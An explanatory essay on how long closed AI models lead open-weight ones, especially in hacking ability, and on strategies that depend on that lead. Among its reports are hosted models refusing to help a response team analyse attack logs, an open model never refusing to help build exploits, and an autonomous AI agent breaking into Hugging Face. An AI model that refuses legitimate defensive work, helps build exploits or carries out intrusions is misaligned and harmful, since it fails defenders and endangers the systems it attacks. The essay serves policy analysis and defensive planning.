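# Safety strategies that rely on a frontier lead time, and what happens when it shrinks

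## What a lead time is and why it runs out

In AI safety, a lead time is the time a protective measure has to work before the people it targets get an equally capable AI model that the measure doesn't cover. Many proposals for limiting harm from advanced AI depend on a lead time. They assume that only a few companies will have the most capable models for some months or years, and that developers, governments or software makers can use that time to limit harm.

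An AI model like those behind ChatGPT and Claude is a very large file of numbers, called weights. During training, computers adjust these weights using enormous quantities of text and other data. Training a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable at a given time, takes a great deal of computing power ("compute") and money, but copying the finished file costs next to nothing.

Most frontier developers keep their models' weights private and sell hosted access, so customers send requests to the developer's servers. The developer can monitor the traffic, refuse a request or close an account. It can do none of this with an open-weight model, because anyone can download the weights, run them on their own machines, retrain them and remove the model's refusals. The developer cannot take the weights back. The lag is the time between a closed model reaching some level of capability and an open-weight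 model matching it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives estimates of 3 to 12 months, depending on the capability.

### Three leads that are easy to confuse

Writers on AI policy use "lead" for three different gaps. One is the lead of closed models over open-weight ones, which the lag measures. It matters most for misuse, because a criminal whom a developer would refuse or ban can download an open-weight model instead.

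Another kind of lead is that of one developer or country over its rivals. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined scores on 38 tests to place 179 models on a single scale of ability. The frontier was rising by about 0.55 units a year, and the ten best models, from several companies, were within about 0.2 units of each other, which is a little over four months of progress at that pace.

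People confuse this gap between the United States and China with the open-weight lag because of which companies publish weights. In *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, Lambert (2026) noted that the open-weight models people discuss now all come from China, whereas previously they were almost always Meta's Llama models. A headline about how far China trails the United States and one about how far open models trail closed ones may therefore rest on the same comparison. But the two gaps can change independently. If the leading Chinese companies stopped publishing weights, the open-weight lag would grow, though those companies would be no further behind their American rivals.

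The last kind of lead is that of defenders over attackers. It takes more than access to a better model, since finding a software flaw doesn't protect a hospital until someone installs the repair. Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which *Monday AI Radar 21* described as a head start for key companies, is an attempt to turn a lead in models into a lead in defence. Defenders can fail to get ahead even with a long lead in models, and can get ahead without one if they make repairs quickly enough.

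### Why any fixed capability spreads

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, set out the economics in a small formal model. A developer spends an amount of money *i* on compute. The hardware of the day converts it into a number of operations, f_h(i), and the algorithms of the day convert those operations into performance:

p = f_a(f_h(i))

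Both functions rise over time because chips get cheaper and algorithms get better. As they rise, the money needed to reach a given performance *p* falls, so more people can reach it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. The performance that a given level of spending *i* buys also rises, for the largest spenders as well as everyone else. This is the performance effect.

The access effect can be fast, as it was in image recognition. Between 2012 and 2022, better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given accuracy every nine months, while the computation a dollar could buy doubled about every two years. Together, these trends halved the cost roughly every six and a half months. Recorded prices fell at a similar rate. Training a classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

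Training GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later another company, Mosaic, was offering the same performance for a tenth of the price. Training frontier models meanwhile grew more expensive, with GPT-4 reportedly costing up to $100 million by 2023. Leaders stay ahead by spending more and keeping their best algorithms unpublished, so they usually encounter new abilities first, including dangerous ones. They lose this advantage on tasks with a ceiling, such as reading handwritten digits, because extra performance stops being useful and followers catch up.

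It is uncertain how quickly the training compute needed for a fixed capability is falling for today's language models. Ho and colleagues related a model's capability C to its training compute F by C = k log F + b, where *k* is the return on extra compute and *b* is the quality of the algorithms. If *b* rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for the same C shrinks by a factor of exp(Δb/k). Their central values, Δb = 0.297 and *k* = 0.168, give a reduction of about sixfold a year. The range runs from no improvement to fiftyfold, mostly because they estimated *k* from only three families of Llama models.

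MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates how quickly the training compute that followers need to reach a given level of ability falls. For each level, the analysis fits a line through the successive models that reached it with less training compute than any before. The weighted average was about 60-fold a year and the median 16-fold. The author's overall expectation was 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. A higher rate than at the frontier is to be expected, because followers know that the ability can be reached and can learn from the leader's outputs. The estimate may also be inflated because, as a critic pointed out in the discussion under the analysis, developers are more likely to have tuned later models to the tests. It is also unstable, since the analysis's rates for individual levels of ability range from about 2-fold to almost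 30,000-fold a year.

This uncertainty affects who could reproduce a dangerous ability, and how soon. Suppose the ability first appears in a model that cost $100 million to train, and chip prices stay as they are. If the cost of reproducing it falls sixfold a year, it will be about $17 million after one year and $2.8 million after two. If the cost falls 20-fold a year, it will be $5 million and then $250,000. After two years, only companies could afford it at the slower rate, but a small group could pay for it at the faster rate, provided it also had people who knew how to run the training.

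### How a lead ends

Falling costs lead to independent development, in which a second organisation trains its own model. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi et al., 2024) cites an estimate that 29 organisations had by then trained 56 models with more compute than GPT-3. Several other routes are faster because they let the follower skip part of the work.

In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another so that it acquires some of the other's abilities. Hosted access allows this because it supplies the outputs. Competitors, states or major terrorist groups might try to steal a model's weights, which would give them the model without any training. Insiders can leak weights, as happened when Meta's first Llama model appeared online a week after the company began giving it to researchers on request. A single rival can also lawfully end everybody's lead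 by publishing its own weights, and nobody can reverse the release. Meta published the weights of Llama 2 in July 2023.

A lead can end without a new model. Better software around a model, or access to specialised data, can make already public weights more dangerous than they were at release. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) gives the example of combining a model with sensitive biological data. More compute at the time of use can have a similar effect. Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, describes models that keep improving as the user applies more compute to each task, well beyond the amounts their developers used per task in training. Tests at release can therefore understate what the same weights will do later, and the lag between two models' releases does not capture these gains.

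### Adaptation buffers and the nonproliferation debate

If dangerous abilities spread, governments can try to stop the spread or prepare for it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes the fullest case for stopping it. It proposes treating advanced AI much as states treat fissile material. Governments would track high-end chips and prevent smuggling, developers would guard model weights against terrorists and disloyal insiders, and hosted models would have safeguards and customer checks. States would also agree not to allow the release of weights for models with the skills of an expert virologist. These measures are aimed at "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states. The paper has a separate plan, based on deterrence, for rivalry between great powers.

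In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner agrees that AI misuse is a danger but argues against nonproliferation as the remedy. She distinguishes policies that target the frontier, meaning the best models at any moment, whatever they can do, from policies that target a fixed capability, such as being able to help a novice attack the power grid. Controls on chips can work for a frontier target, because the newest models need clusters that may hold hundreds of thousands of leading-edge chips. But they can't stop someone from putting eight chips in a basement, and after a few years eight chips may be enough to reach the fixed capability. Toner compares this to a nuclear weapon that needed less uranium every year. Inspectors would begin with enrichment plants and end up watching anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces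 of uranium.

Hendrycks and colleagues base their case for chip controls on a correlation of over 95% between training compute and test performance. Toner can accept that more compute produces more ability at any given time, but the correlation does not show how much compute the same ability will need three years later.

Toner's alternative is to use what she calls the adaptation buffer, the time between when a dangerous capability first clearly comes into view and when it becomes widely available. During that time, society knows roughly what attackers will soon be able to do, so critical infrastructure operators can rework their security, for instance, and health agencies can stockpile protective equipment. Toner suggests that developers can lengthen the buffer by delaying open equivalents of new frontier models, and that better forecasting can make it start sooner. When she wrote, she thought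 the buffer had already begun for one capability, helping novices make known pathogens, because OpenAI was reporting that its models were close to it.

The two sides disagree less than the titles suggest. *Superintelligence Strategy* calls nonproliferation "not a permanent solution to malicious use" and says that it gives policymakers time to strengthen society, although Toner reads the paper as a plan to prevent access indefinitely. The two sides still disagree about how long controls on a fixed capability can hold, and how intrusive they must become to do so. The evidence on costs favours Toner on the first point, even at the slower estimates.

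Some people reply to Toner that the frontier is still what matters, because defenders can always use a better model than the attackers have. She thinks this works to some extent in some cases. Pilz and colleagues explain why it will not work everywhere. A better model may find software flaws before a weaker one can exploit them, but even a very capable protein predictor may not find a cure for a toxic agent that a somewhat weaker model helped to design.

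Toner also concedes that her own strategy may fail. The buffer could turn out too short or the defences too hard to build, and a new technique could suddenly make models already in circulation much better at hacking. She writes "I don't particularly like our chances" if several new threats arrive within a few years, alongside economic and geopolitical upheaval.

Progress has sped up since. In November 2026 Scripps News's *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported an outside estimate that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year before. The underlying analysis, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), is hard to check because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative. Faster progress at the frontier shortens the lag only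 if followers speed up more than leaders. Even if the lag stays the same, new dangers arrive closer together, so the buffer for one begins before defenders have finished preparing for the last.

### Changing the models or changing society

Bernardi and colleagues sort the possible responses by where they act in a five-step path to harm: someone develops a capability, it diffuses to users, someone uses it dangerously, a first harm occurs, and wider damage follows. Capability-modifying measures, such as training a model to refuse or keeping its weights private, act on development and diffusion. Adaptation takes the spread of the capability as given and acts on the later steps.

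Their example is a criminal who uses a model to write deceptive emails tailored to a company's staff. The company can make the attempt harder by keeping staff contact details private. It can defend itself by training employees and limiting who may open sensitive files. It can also reduce the damage from a successful theft by planting false documents among the real ones. None of these measures depends on which model wrote the emails.

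Capability-modifying measures weaken as developers multiply, because a rule about an absolute level of ability must cover ever smaller organisations and eventually private individuals. Adaptation does not weaken in this way, but it is slow to build. Societies took decades to act on the known harms of smoking, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls current efforts to build resilience to AI "uneven and largely untested". Open weights can help defenders build their own tools. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), the net effect of open weights depends on whether such defences spread faster than open models improve and reach attackers.

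### Measures that assume a lead

Some measures work only while a lead lasts, and others use it to build something that keeps working afterwards. The main ones need the time for the following purposes:

- Staged release, or publishing a model in steps, gives the developer time to watch for harm before the next step and gives everyone else time to prepare.
- Hosted access with safeguards builds nothing lasting. It denies help to a misuser for as long as that person has no adequate substitute.
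- Early access for defenders has to last until they have found the flaws in important software, written the repairs and got people to install them.
- Emergency patching needs a gap between the announcement of a flaw and the first working attack, whoever has the better model.
- Biological defences such as vaccines, stockpiles and the screening of DNA orders take years to put in place.
- Chip controls and compute thresholds slow down rivals or would-be misusers, so that governments can negotiate or other defences can mature.
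- A leading developer that wants to spend its lead on alignment, the work of making AI systems reliably do what people intend, needs enough distance from its rivals to slow down without losing first place.
- Removing dangerous abilities before releasing open weights helps until someone restores them or another open model has them, and defenders have that long to prepare.

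## How far open-weight models are behind

Most measurements from the past year put the best open-weight models between three and ten months behind the best closed ones. Researchers usually measure the lag by testing an open-weight model, then finding when a closed model first performed as well. But they use different tests and different rules for what counts as catching up, so estimates for a single model can be six months apart.

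### General ability

Epoch AI, a research group, combines results from many benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks) into a single score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. In October 2025, Epoch AI used the index to estimate that open-weight models had been 3.5 months behind on average since January 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The lag varied a great deal over that period. In the summer of 2024, Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B was briefly level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best closed model at the time.

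In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated a lag of four months using a different method. For every day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open-weight model available, found the most recent date on which the closed frontier had not been significantly better, and then averaged the gaps. Epoch resampled the benchmark results at random many times to account for uncertainty in the scores. Its test for "significantly better" was generous to open models, because it counted one as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the resamples. When Epoch required the open model's main score to be higher, the lag rose to six months.

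*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how many days an open-weight model is behind the first closed model to reach its score on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when its weights came out, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025. In 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which was 95 days behind, and then Kimi K3.1 Pro, which was 64 days behind. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, was 175 days behind on 1 December 2026.

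The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found a longer lag. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from April 2026, on nine benchmarks in hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. The model performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released roughly eight months earlier.

CAISI borrowed its scoring from the statistics of school exams. Each model *i* has an ability θ_i, each task *j* has a difficulty δ_j, and the model solves the task with probability

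p_ij = σ(θ_i − δ_j)

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. CAISI finds the values that best fit the results and puts ability on a scale where 200 extra points triple the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5, released a day before it, scored 1,260. On a task that DeepSeek's model has an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5 should therefore succeed about 93% of the time.

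Two months later the lag looked shorter, at about six months. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) judged that the Chinese model, released on 16 June, was probably the most capable open-weight model yet. Its overall ability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025.

### Hacking ability

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked the hacking ability of AI models since 2023. Its first public analysis of the lag, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro in two ways.

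The first test was a set of 70 narrow tasks, each needing a specific skill such as finding a software flaw, taking a program apart to see how it works, or breaking a code. AISI graded 18 as suitable for someone technical with little security experience, 25 for an apprentice, 19 for a practitioner and 8 for an expert with over ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) per attempt. GLM-5.2 did about as well at all four levels of difficulty as the best closed models from four months before it, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

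The other test, The Last Ones, is a simulated attack on a company's network, with 32 steps across about 20 computers. AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to finish it. Each model made ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then stalled. Overall, it got as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't at the frontier of hacking ability even when it was new.

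AISI put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months in its internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The new range fits GLM-5.2 better than DeepSeek V4 Pro, whose result on the simulated network implies a lag of more than seven months.

The open models were also much cheaper at their developers' advertised prices:

| Comparison | Closed model | Open-weight model |
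|---|---|---|
| One 100-million-token run on the simulated network | Opus 4.5 or 4.6: about $85 | GLM-5.2: about $46 |
| The same run | Opus 4.5 or 4.6: about $85 | DeepSeek V4 Pro: $1.19 |
| Average narrow task that both models always solved | Opus 4.6: $15.17 | GLM-5.2: $6.12 |
| Average narrow task that both models always solved | Opus 4.5: $12.50 | DeepSeek V4 Pro: $0.28 |

The prices for narrow tasks are the fairer comparison, because both models finished the same work. On the simulated network, DeepSeek's run cost less but also achieved less, though an attacker could buy about 70 DeepSeek runs for the price of one Opus run. AISI used other companies to host the open models, so real costs may differ.

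The study has several limits. AISI probably underestimated the open models slightly, because it made no special effort to get the best out of them. It had fewer simulated networks than narrow tasks and treats the network results as weaker evidence. The networks had no defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off alarms. When a model stalled, AISI could not tell whether it lacked a hacking skill or had lost track of a long task. The results also don't show how quickly open models will match Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models from April 2026 that brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI had seen.

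CAISI reached the same conclusion about GLM-5.2 using different tests. It found that the model was about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6, which is four months older. This agreement makes the figure for narrow tasks more credible. CAISI also found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests, but in ten longer tasks it never refused to help build an exploit (a working attack on a software flaw).

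The two institutes then tested Kimi K3 together, shortly before Moonshot was due to publish its weights. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found that it reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. On ExploitBench, a set of 41 recent flaws in the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code, Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 24%. Kimi K3 never managed to run arbitrary code on the target, the most serious result, while the best models did so for about 20 of the 41 flaws.

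Kimi K3 was therefore well behind, although the institutes did not express the gap in months. It still completed all 32 steps in one of its ten attempts. The institutes concluded that it can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone directs it to and gives it a way in. For a company with such a network, this ability matters more than how far Kimi K3 is behind the frontier.

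Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Epoch AI, October 2026) gives the most recent measurement of the lag in hacking ability, six to seven months. The leading open model was GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2. The index used to estimate the lag combines about fifteen benchmarks that mostly measure how well models build exploits, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*. Mythos Preview was a major advance in that skill, which may be why this lag is longer than the one on AISI's broader set of narrow tasks.

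### Why the figures differ

At least three evaluations give different estimates of how far DeepSeek V4 Pro is behind the frontier. It was about two months behind in its developer's own results, five months behind on AISI's narrow hacking tasks, and eight months behind in CAISI's overall assessment.

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of benchmarks. DeepSeek's model was close to GPT-5.5 on well-known public tests, scoring 90% against 96% on graduate-level science questions and 97% against 100% on a mathematics exam. It was much further behind on a private software engineering test that CAISI had built (44% against 78%) and on abstract reasoning puzzles that were mostly secret (46% against 79%). CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, so it did not pick them to make DeepSeek look weak.

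*How far behind are open models* (2026), an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared open and closed models on 17 benchmarks. For each benchmark, it measured the time between a closed model first passing a threshold, usually set at every 5%, and an open model passing the same one. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview passed several thresholds on 12 September 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 passed them on 20 January 2025, 4.3 months later. From about 110 such measurements, the analysis estimated that open models were four to six months behind on public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on private ones.

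The likely explanation is that developers of open models train more heavily on the kinds of questions that public tests contain, or fail to remove the test questions from their training data. The analysis also includes speculation that the lag on real work is even longer, because large closed developers have more customers to learn from and care less about benchmark scores.

Other features of the private tests may exaggerate the lag. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through other hosting companies, whose versions sometimes work less well than the originals. OpenAI had access to some of the problems in FrontierMath, one of the private benchmarks, and this could have raised closed models' scores. A test's difficulty also affects the gap it shows, whether or not its questions are secret. CAISI's hacking challenges were public, yet DeepSeek scored 32% on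 them against GPT-5.5's 71%. When the best models score close to 100%, as they do on the mathematics exams, the test has little room left to show a difference.

Open-weight models also tend to lag further behind on long tasks than on short ones, as GLM-5.2 did in AISI's study. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, connected this with the common industry view that open models can look strong on the surface but generalise less well. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which sells closed models, and AISI was more cautious about what caused the stalls.

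All these estimates measure the lag from when a closed model reaches the public or a tester. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, and Epoch AI points out that they do not always release their best ones. Developers may therefore be further ahead than any published figure indicates. This extra lead protects others only if someone uses the private model to prepare defences.

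The figures can overstate the gap for misuse. The American institute tested closed models with their outer layer of safeguards switched off, to measure their full capabilities. A criminal using the public version would get less help than the tested version could give, and might find a downloaded open model more useful even though it is weaker.

### How the lag grows between releases

The lag changes from day to day. For example, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. The model scored 337 on the index that Raschka used, a level Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier, on 1 September. Nobody had released a better open-weight model by 3 December, 29 days later, so the lag had grown to 93 days.

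The lag grows by one day each day until a better open model comes out, then drops. If an open model is L₀ days behind at release and remains the best open model for R days, the average lag over that period is L₀ + R/2. For example, if Kimi K3.1 Pro remained the best for 60 days, the lag would rise from 64 days to 124 and average 94. An average over every day, like Epoch AI's, is therefore higher than a measurement on release days, even with the same models and tests.

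Defenders had 64 days to prepare for what Fable 5.1 could do before an open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched it. The 93-day figure measures how old the best open model's level of ability had become. It includes 29 days that gave defenders no extra time to prepare, because Kimi K3.1 Pro was already available to download.

Nobody can yet measure the lag for newer abilities. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 368, and no open-weight model had reached that score by 3 December. The LessWrong analysis calls how long open models will take to match today's best the forward-looking question. Only the backward-looking question, about levels that open models have already reached, can be answered now, so defenders have to estimate the next lag from past ones.

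### Whether the lag is shrinking

Clark read AISI's results as a sign that the gap is closing. Other series do not support this:

| Date | Source | Tests | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | General | About 3 months, average since 2023 |
| May 2026 | CAISI | General | 8 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | General | 4 months, or 6 under the stricter rule |
| July 2026 | CAISI | General | 6 months |
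| July 2026 | AISI | Hacking | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 in 2025 |
| October 2026 | Barry | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| December 2026 | Raschka | General | 93 days, up from 64 at release |

The rows use different tests and rules, so the differences between them do not show a trend. Comparisons within a single series are more useful, but the trends differ from one series to another. AISI's estimate of the lag fell. Epoch AI's estimate of the general lag rose slightly, but its method changed and the new figure is within the old margin of error. The LessWrong analysis found that the lag was shortest in January 2025, when DeepSeek-R1 came out, and has since grown on both public and private benchmarks.

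Estimates of the lag can depend heavily on the choice of test. In June 2026, Dborin (2026), in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, extended a linear trend in the lag on Artificial Analysis's main index and projected that it would reach zero on 3 December. He doubted the result because when he repeated the exercise on 18 separate benchmarks, the average lag was almost flat at just under five months. On 3 December, Raschka's count, which used another index from the same company, was 93 days.

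*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that it is a mistake to use one fixed set of benchmarks for every period, because each benchmark suits the models of its time. A test from 2024 may no longer separate the best models, while one from 2026 may be too hard for older models.

The safest reading is that the lag has stayed within a range of a few months and has not been shown to be growing or shrinking. Even if the lag is constant, the gap in ability can widen because the frontier is moving faster. AISI tracks the length of hacking task that the best models can complete 80% of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months. A model six months behind would handle tasks about 1.7 times shorter than the frontier's at the older rate, and 2.4 times shorter at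 the newer one. A defender with the best closed model might therefore have a bigger advantage over an attacker with open weights than before, though no more lead time.

### Downloading a model and being able to use it

Anyone can download the leading open-weight models, but few people own a computer that can run them. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, according to *Kimi K3’s Cyber Capabilities Are Real* (Park, 2026). At one byte each, they fill 2.8 terabytes. An Nvidia H200, a chip common in data centres, has 141 gigabytes of memory, so it takes 20 of them just to hold the model. Storing each weight in half a byte would halve the number of chips but might reduce the model's quality. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on rented chips of this class.

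Renting makes the hardware much less of an obstacle. Companies that host open models sell access by the token, so a DeepSeek run on AISI's simulated network can cost $1.19. These companies could monitor requests, which may restore some of the control that is lost when weights are open. Someone who rents bare machines and installs the model avoids that monitoring, but needs more money and skill.

People who want to run a frontier-level model privately on their own equipment have to wait for a smaller model that performs as well. In August 2025, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year. That delay is not a reliable period of safety against organised criminals or states, who can pay for larger machines.

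### Which figure to use

Software makers and operators of hospitals or power grids should plan around the lower end of the estimates for hacking, about four months, because leaving systems open to attack is worse than wasting some money by preparing too early. The four months begin when the closed model appears, so some of that time has usually passed before most defenders start work.

A developer deciding whether to refuse a type of request needs to know whether an open-weight model can already do that task, which an average lag can't show. For that decision, Kimi K3's single complete run through The Last Ones is more informative than its 95-day lag on a general index.

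Open-weight models are four to six months behind the frontier on public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on private ones. The longer figure is probably a better guide to how well open models will handle unfamiliar work. It is a poor basis for deciding how quickly to build defences, though, because open models may catch up sooner on the one skill an attacker needs.

None of these figures measures the lag for biological weapons. AISI warns against extending its results beyond hacking. CAISI's biology questions for GLM-5.2 tested how readily and fully the model answered, not whether its answers were correct.

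A company that wants to know how much it could slow down without losing first place needs to compare its models with its rivals' best private ones, which outsiders can't test.

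## How to calculate whether a head start is long enough

AISI describes the lag between closed and open-weight models as preparation time for defenders. How much this helps depends on how quickly they can use it. A six-month lag does little for a hospital that needs a year to replace its vulnerable software, and may be longer than necessary for one that installs fixes within days.

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) gives a formula for whether a head start is long enough. It applies to a defender-first window, when selected defenders can use a model before the public can. The window gives defenders a real head start only if they finish protecting themselves before adversaries get a substitute (another model good enough for the same purpose).

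### The race between protection and substitutes

The formula has three inputs:

- *m* is the rate at which defenders finish deploying protection, per year.
- *s* is the rate at which adversaries obtain a substitute, per year.
- *w* is the length of the window in years.

A rate of 4 a year means an average wait of three months. Commey assumes that both waits are random and that the rates never change. An adversary who has been looking for six months is therefore no more likely to succeed next week than one who started today. Under these assumptions, the chance that defenders are still unprotected after *t* years is e^(−mt), and the chance that adversaries still have no substitute is e^(−st).

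The chance that defenders finish in a very short interval dt around time *t* is m e^(−mt) dt. Multiplying this by e^(−st) gives the chance that they finish at that moment and adversaries still have nothing. Adding up these chances over every moment from the start of the window to its end gives the chance that protection comes first:

P = ∫₀ʷ m e^(−mt) e^(−st) dt = m/(m + s) × (1 − e^(−(m+s)w))

The fraction m/(m + s) is the chance that defenders would win a race with no time limit. The part in brackets is the chance that at least one side finishes before the window closes.

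Adversaries may have several routes to a substitute, and if the routes are independent, their rates add up. Suppose an adversary would wait an average of one year for an open-weight release, one year for a distilled copy and two years for a chance to steal the weights. The rates are 1, 1 and 0.5 per year, for a total of 2.5, so the average wait for whichever comes first is 4.8 months. Security that ruled out theft would lengthen that wait only to six months.

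### A worked example

Suppose deployment takes three months on average, so *m* is 4, and the window lasts one year. The middle column below uses Commey's formula. In the last column, the substitute instead arrives after a known time L, so only deployment is uncertain and the share of defenders protected in time is 1 − e^(−mL).

| Time until adversaries have a substitute | Chance that protection comes first, if this time is an average | Share protected in time, if this time is certain |
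|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 0.79 | 0.98 |
| 6 months | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| 3 months | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| 1 month | 0.25 | 0.28 |

Uncertainty about when substitutes will arrive hurts defenders, because an early arrival harms them more than a late one helps. When substitutes take three months on average, 28% arrive within the first month.

The measured lag in hacking ability is four to seven months. The chance that this head start is long enough is 0.57 to 0.70 if those figures are averages, and 0.74 to 0.90 if the lag is fixed at those lengths. The truth is probably somewhere between these two cases, because open-weight releases have followed closed ones at fairly steady intervals, but a theft or leak could come at any time.

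Even when a high share of hospitals is protected, many people can remain exposed. If the lag is known to be 12 months, about 180 of 10,000 hospitals would still be unprotected when it ends. If it is known to be three months, about 3,700 would be. Protecting 99% of the hospitals takes 4.6 times the average deployment time, or about 14 months here. To reach 99% within a four-month lag, hospitals would need to finish in 26 days on average.

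Assuming a constant rate also makes short lags look better than they are, because it implies that some defenders finish almost at once. Real deployment involves steps that must be done in order. If there are two steps averaging six weeks each, the share of defenders protected within a one-month lag falls from 0.28 to 0.14, although the average total time is still three months.

### Why a longer window may not help

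Announcing a longer window does not slow down substitutes from elsewhere. If substitutes and deployment both take three months on average, defenders have a 0.43 chance of finishing first within a three-month window. The chance rises to 0.49 with a six-month window and 0.50 with a one-year window. It stays at 0.50 for longer windows because, after a year, either deployment is finished or a substitute has appeared, almost certainly.

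If defenders cut their average deployment time from three months to six weeks, their chance of success in a one-year window rises from 0.50 to 0.67. Commey gives an extreme case in which deployment takes two years on average and substitutes take three months. The chance of success in a one-year window is then 0.11, and a longer window could not raise it above one in nine.

The length of the window matters more when substitutes arrive slowly. If they take a year to arrive on average and deployment takes three months, extending the window from three months to a year raises the chance from 0.57 to 0.79.

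Nobody has measured *m* for a real defender-first window. The closest evidence comes from *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026). Mosk found that companies in Project Glasswing disclosed over twice as many flaws as before, relative to Chinese firms without access, and fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. Mosk could not observe when users installed the fixes, and users are not protected until they do.

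### Restriction may delay the wrong people

The formula treats adversaries as one group, but restriction affects some much more than others. Commey distinguishes sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, from opportunistic ones, who misuse a model mainly because it is easy to get. Sophisticated adversaries may be able to steal weights, distil a hosted model or buy access through intermediaries. Many defenders, such as small hospitals and volunteer software maintainers, can't do any of this and have to wait until someone offers them a model.

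If sophisticated adversaries get substitutes faster than these defenders do, restriction delays the defenders more. Commey shows this by asking how much an immediate release would change each group's position at a later date. If a group obtains substitutes at rate λ, its chance of still lacking one after *t* years is e^(−λt). Release closes that gap, so it adds

q × e^(−λt)

to the group's expected capability, where *q* is how useful the model is to the group. Commey's example values give sophisticated adversaries a rate of 0.95 a year and defenders 0.70. After one year, 39% of the adversaries and 50% of the defenders would still have no substitute. If the model is equally useful to both, release therefore does more for defenders. Opportunistic adversaries have almost no other route, so they gain nearly the full benefit of release.

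The result reverses if defenders find substitutes quickly and adversaries find them slowly. With rates of 0.2 for adversaries and 1.5 for defenders, release adds 3.7 times as much to the adversaries as to the defenders after a year. The result can also reverse if the model is much more useful for attack than for defence.

A developer's safeguards can delay defenders too. In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. To analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker, the company's response team first tried commercial hosted models. These refused because the records contained real attack commands, so the team ran the open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own machines. Commey notes that this single case does not show how often hosted models refuse such work or how long defenders wait for an exception.

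### When open release does better

Commey compares four policies: permanent hosted access, a defender-first window followed by open release, immediate open release with safeguards, and immediate open release with minimal restrictions. Sophisticated users can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model, but he assumes the safeguards still deter some opportunistic users, who may not know how to remove them or may not bother.

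In a simplified version of his analysis, harm rises in proportion to what adversaries can do. Restriction prevents harm by sophisticated adversaries only until they get a substitute. If *r* is the discount rate, which gives less weight to harm further in the future, restriction prevents a fraction r/(r + s) of the harm they would do with immediate access. Open release is better when

g > r/(r + s)

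Here *g* is the net benefit of all the other effects of release, as a fraction of that same harm. It is the value of better defence and wider benefits, minus the harm from opportunistic misuse and from being unable to recall the weights. This formula is a rearrangement of Commey's condition, which he states as a threshold for *s*.

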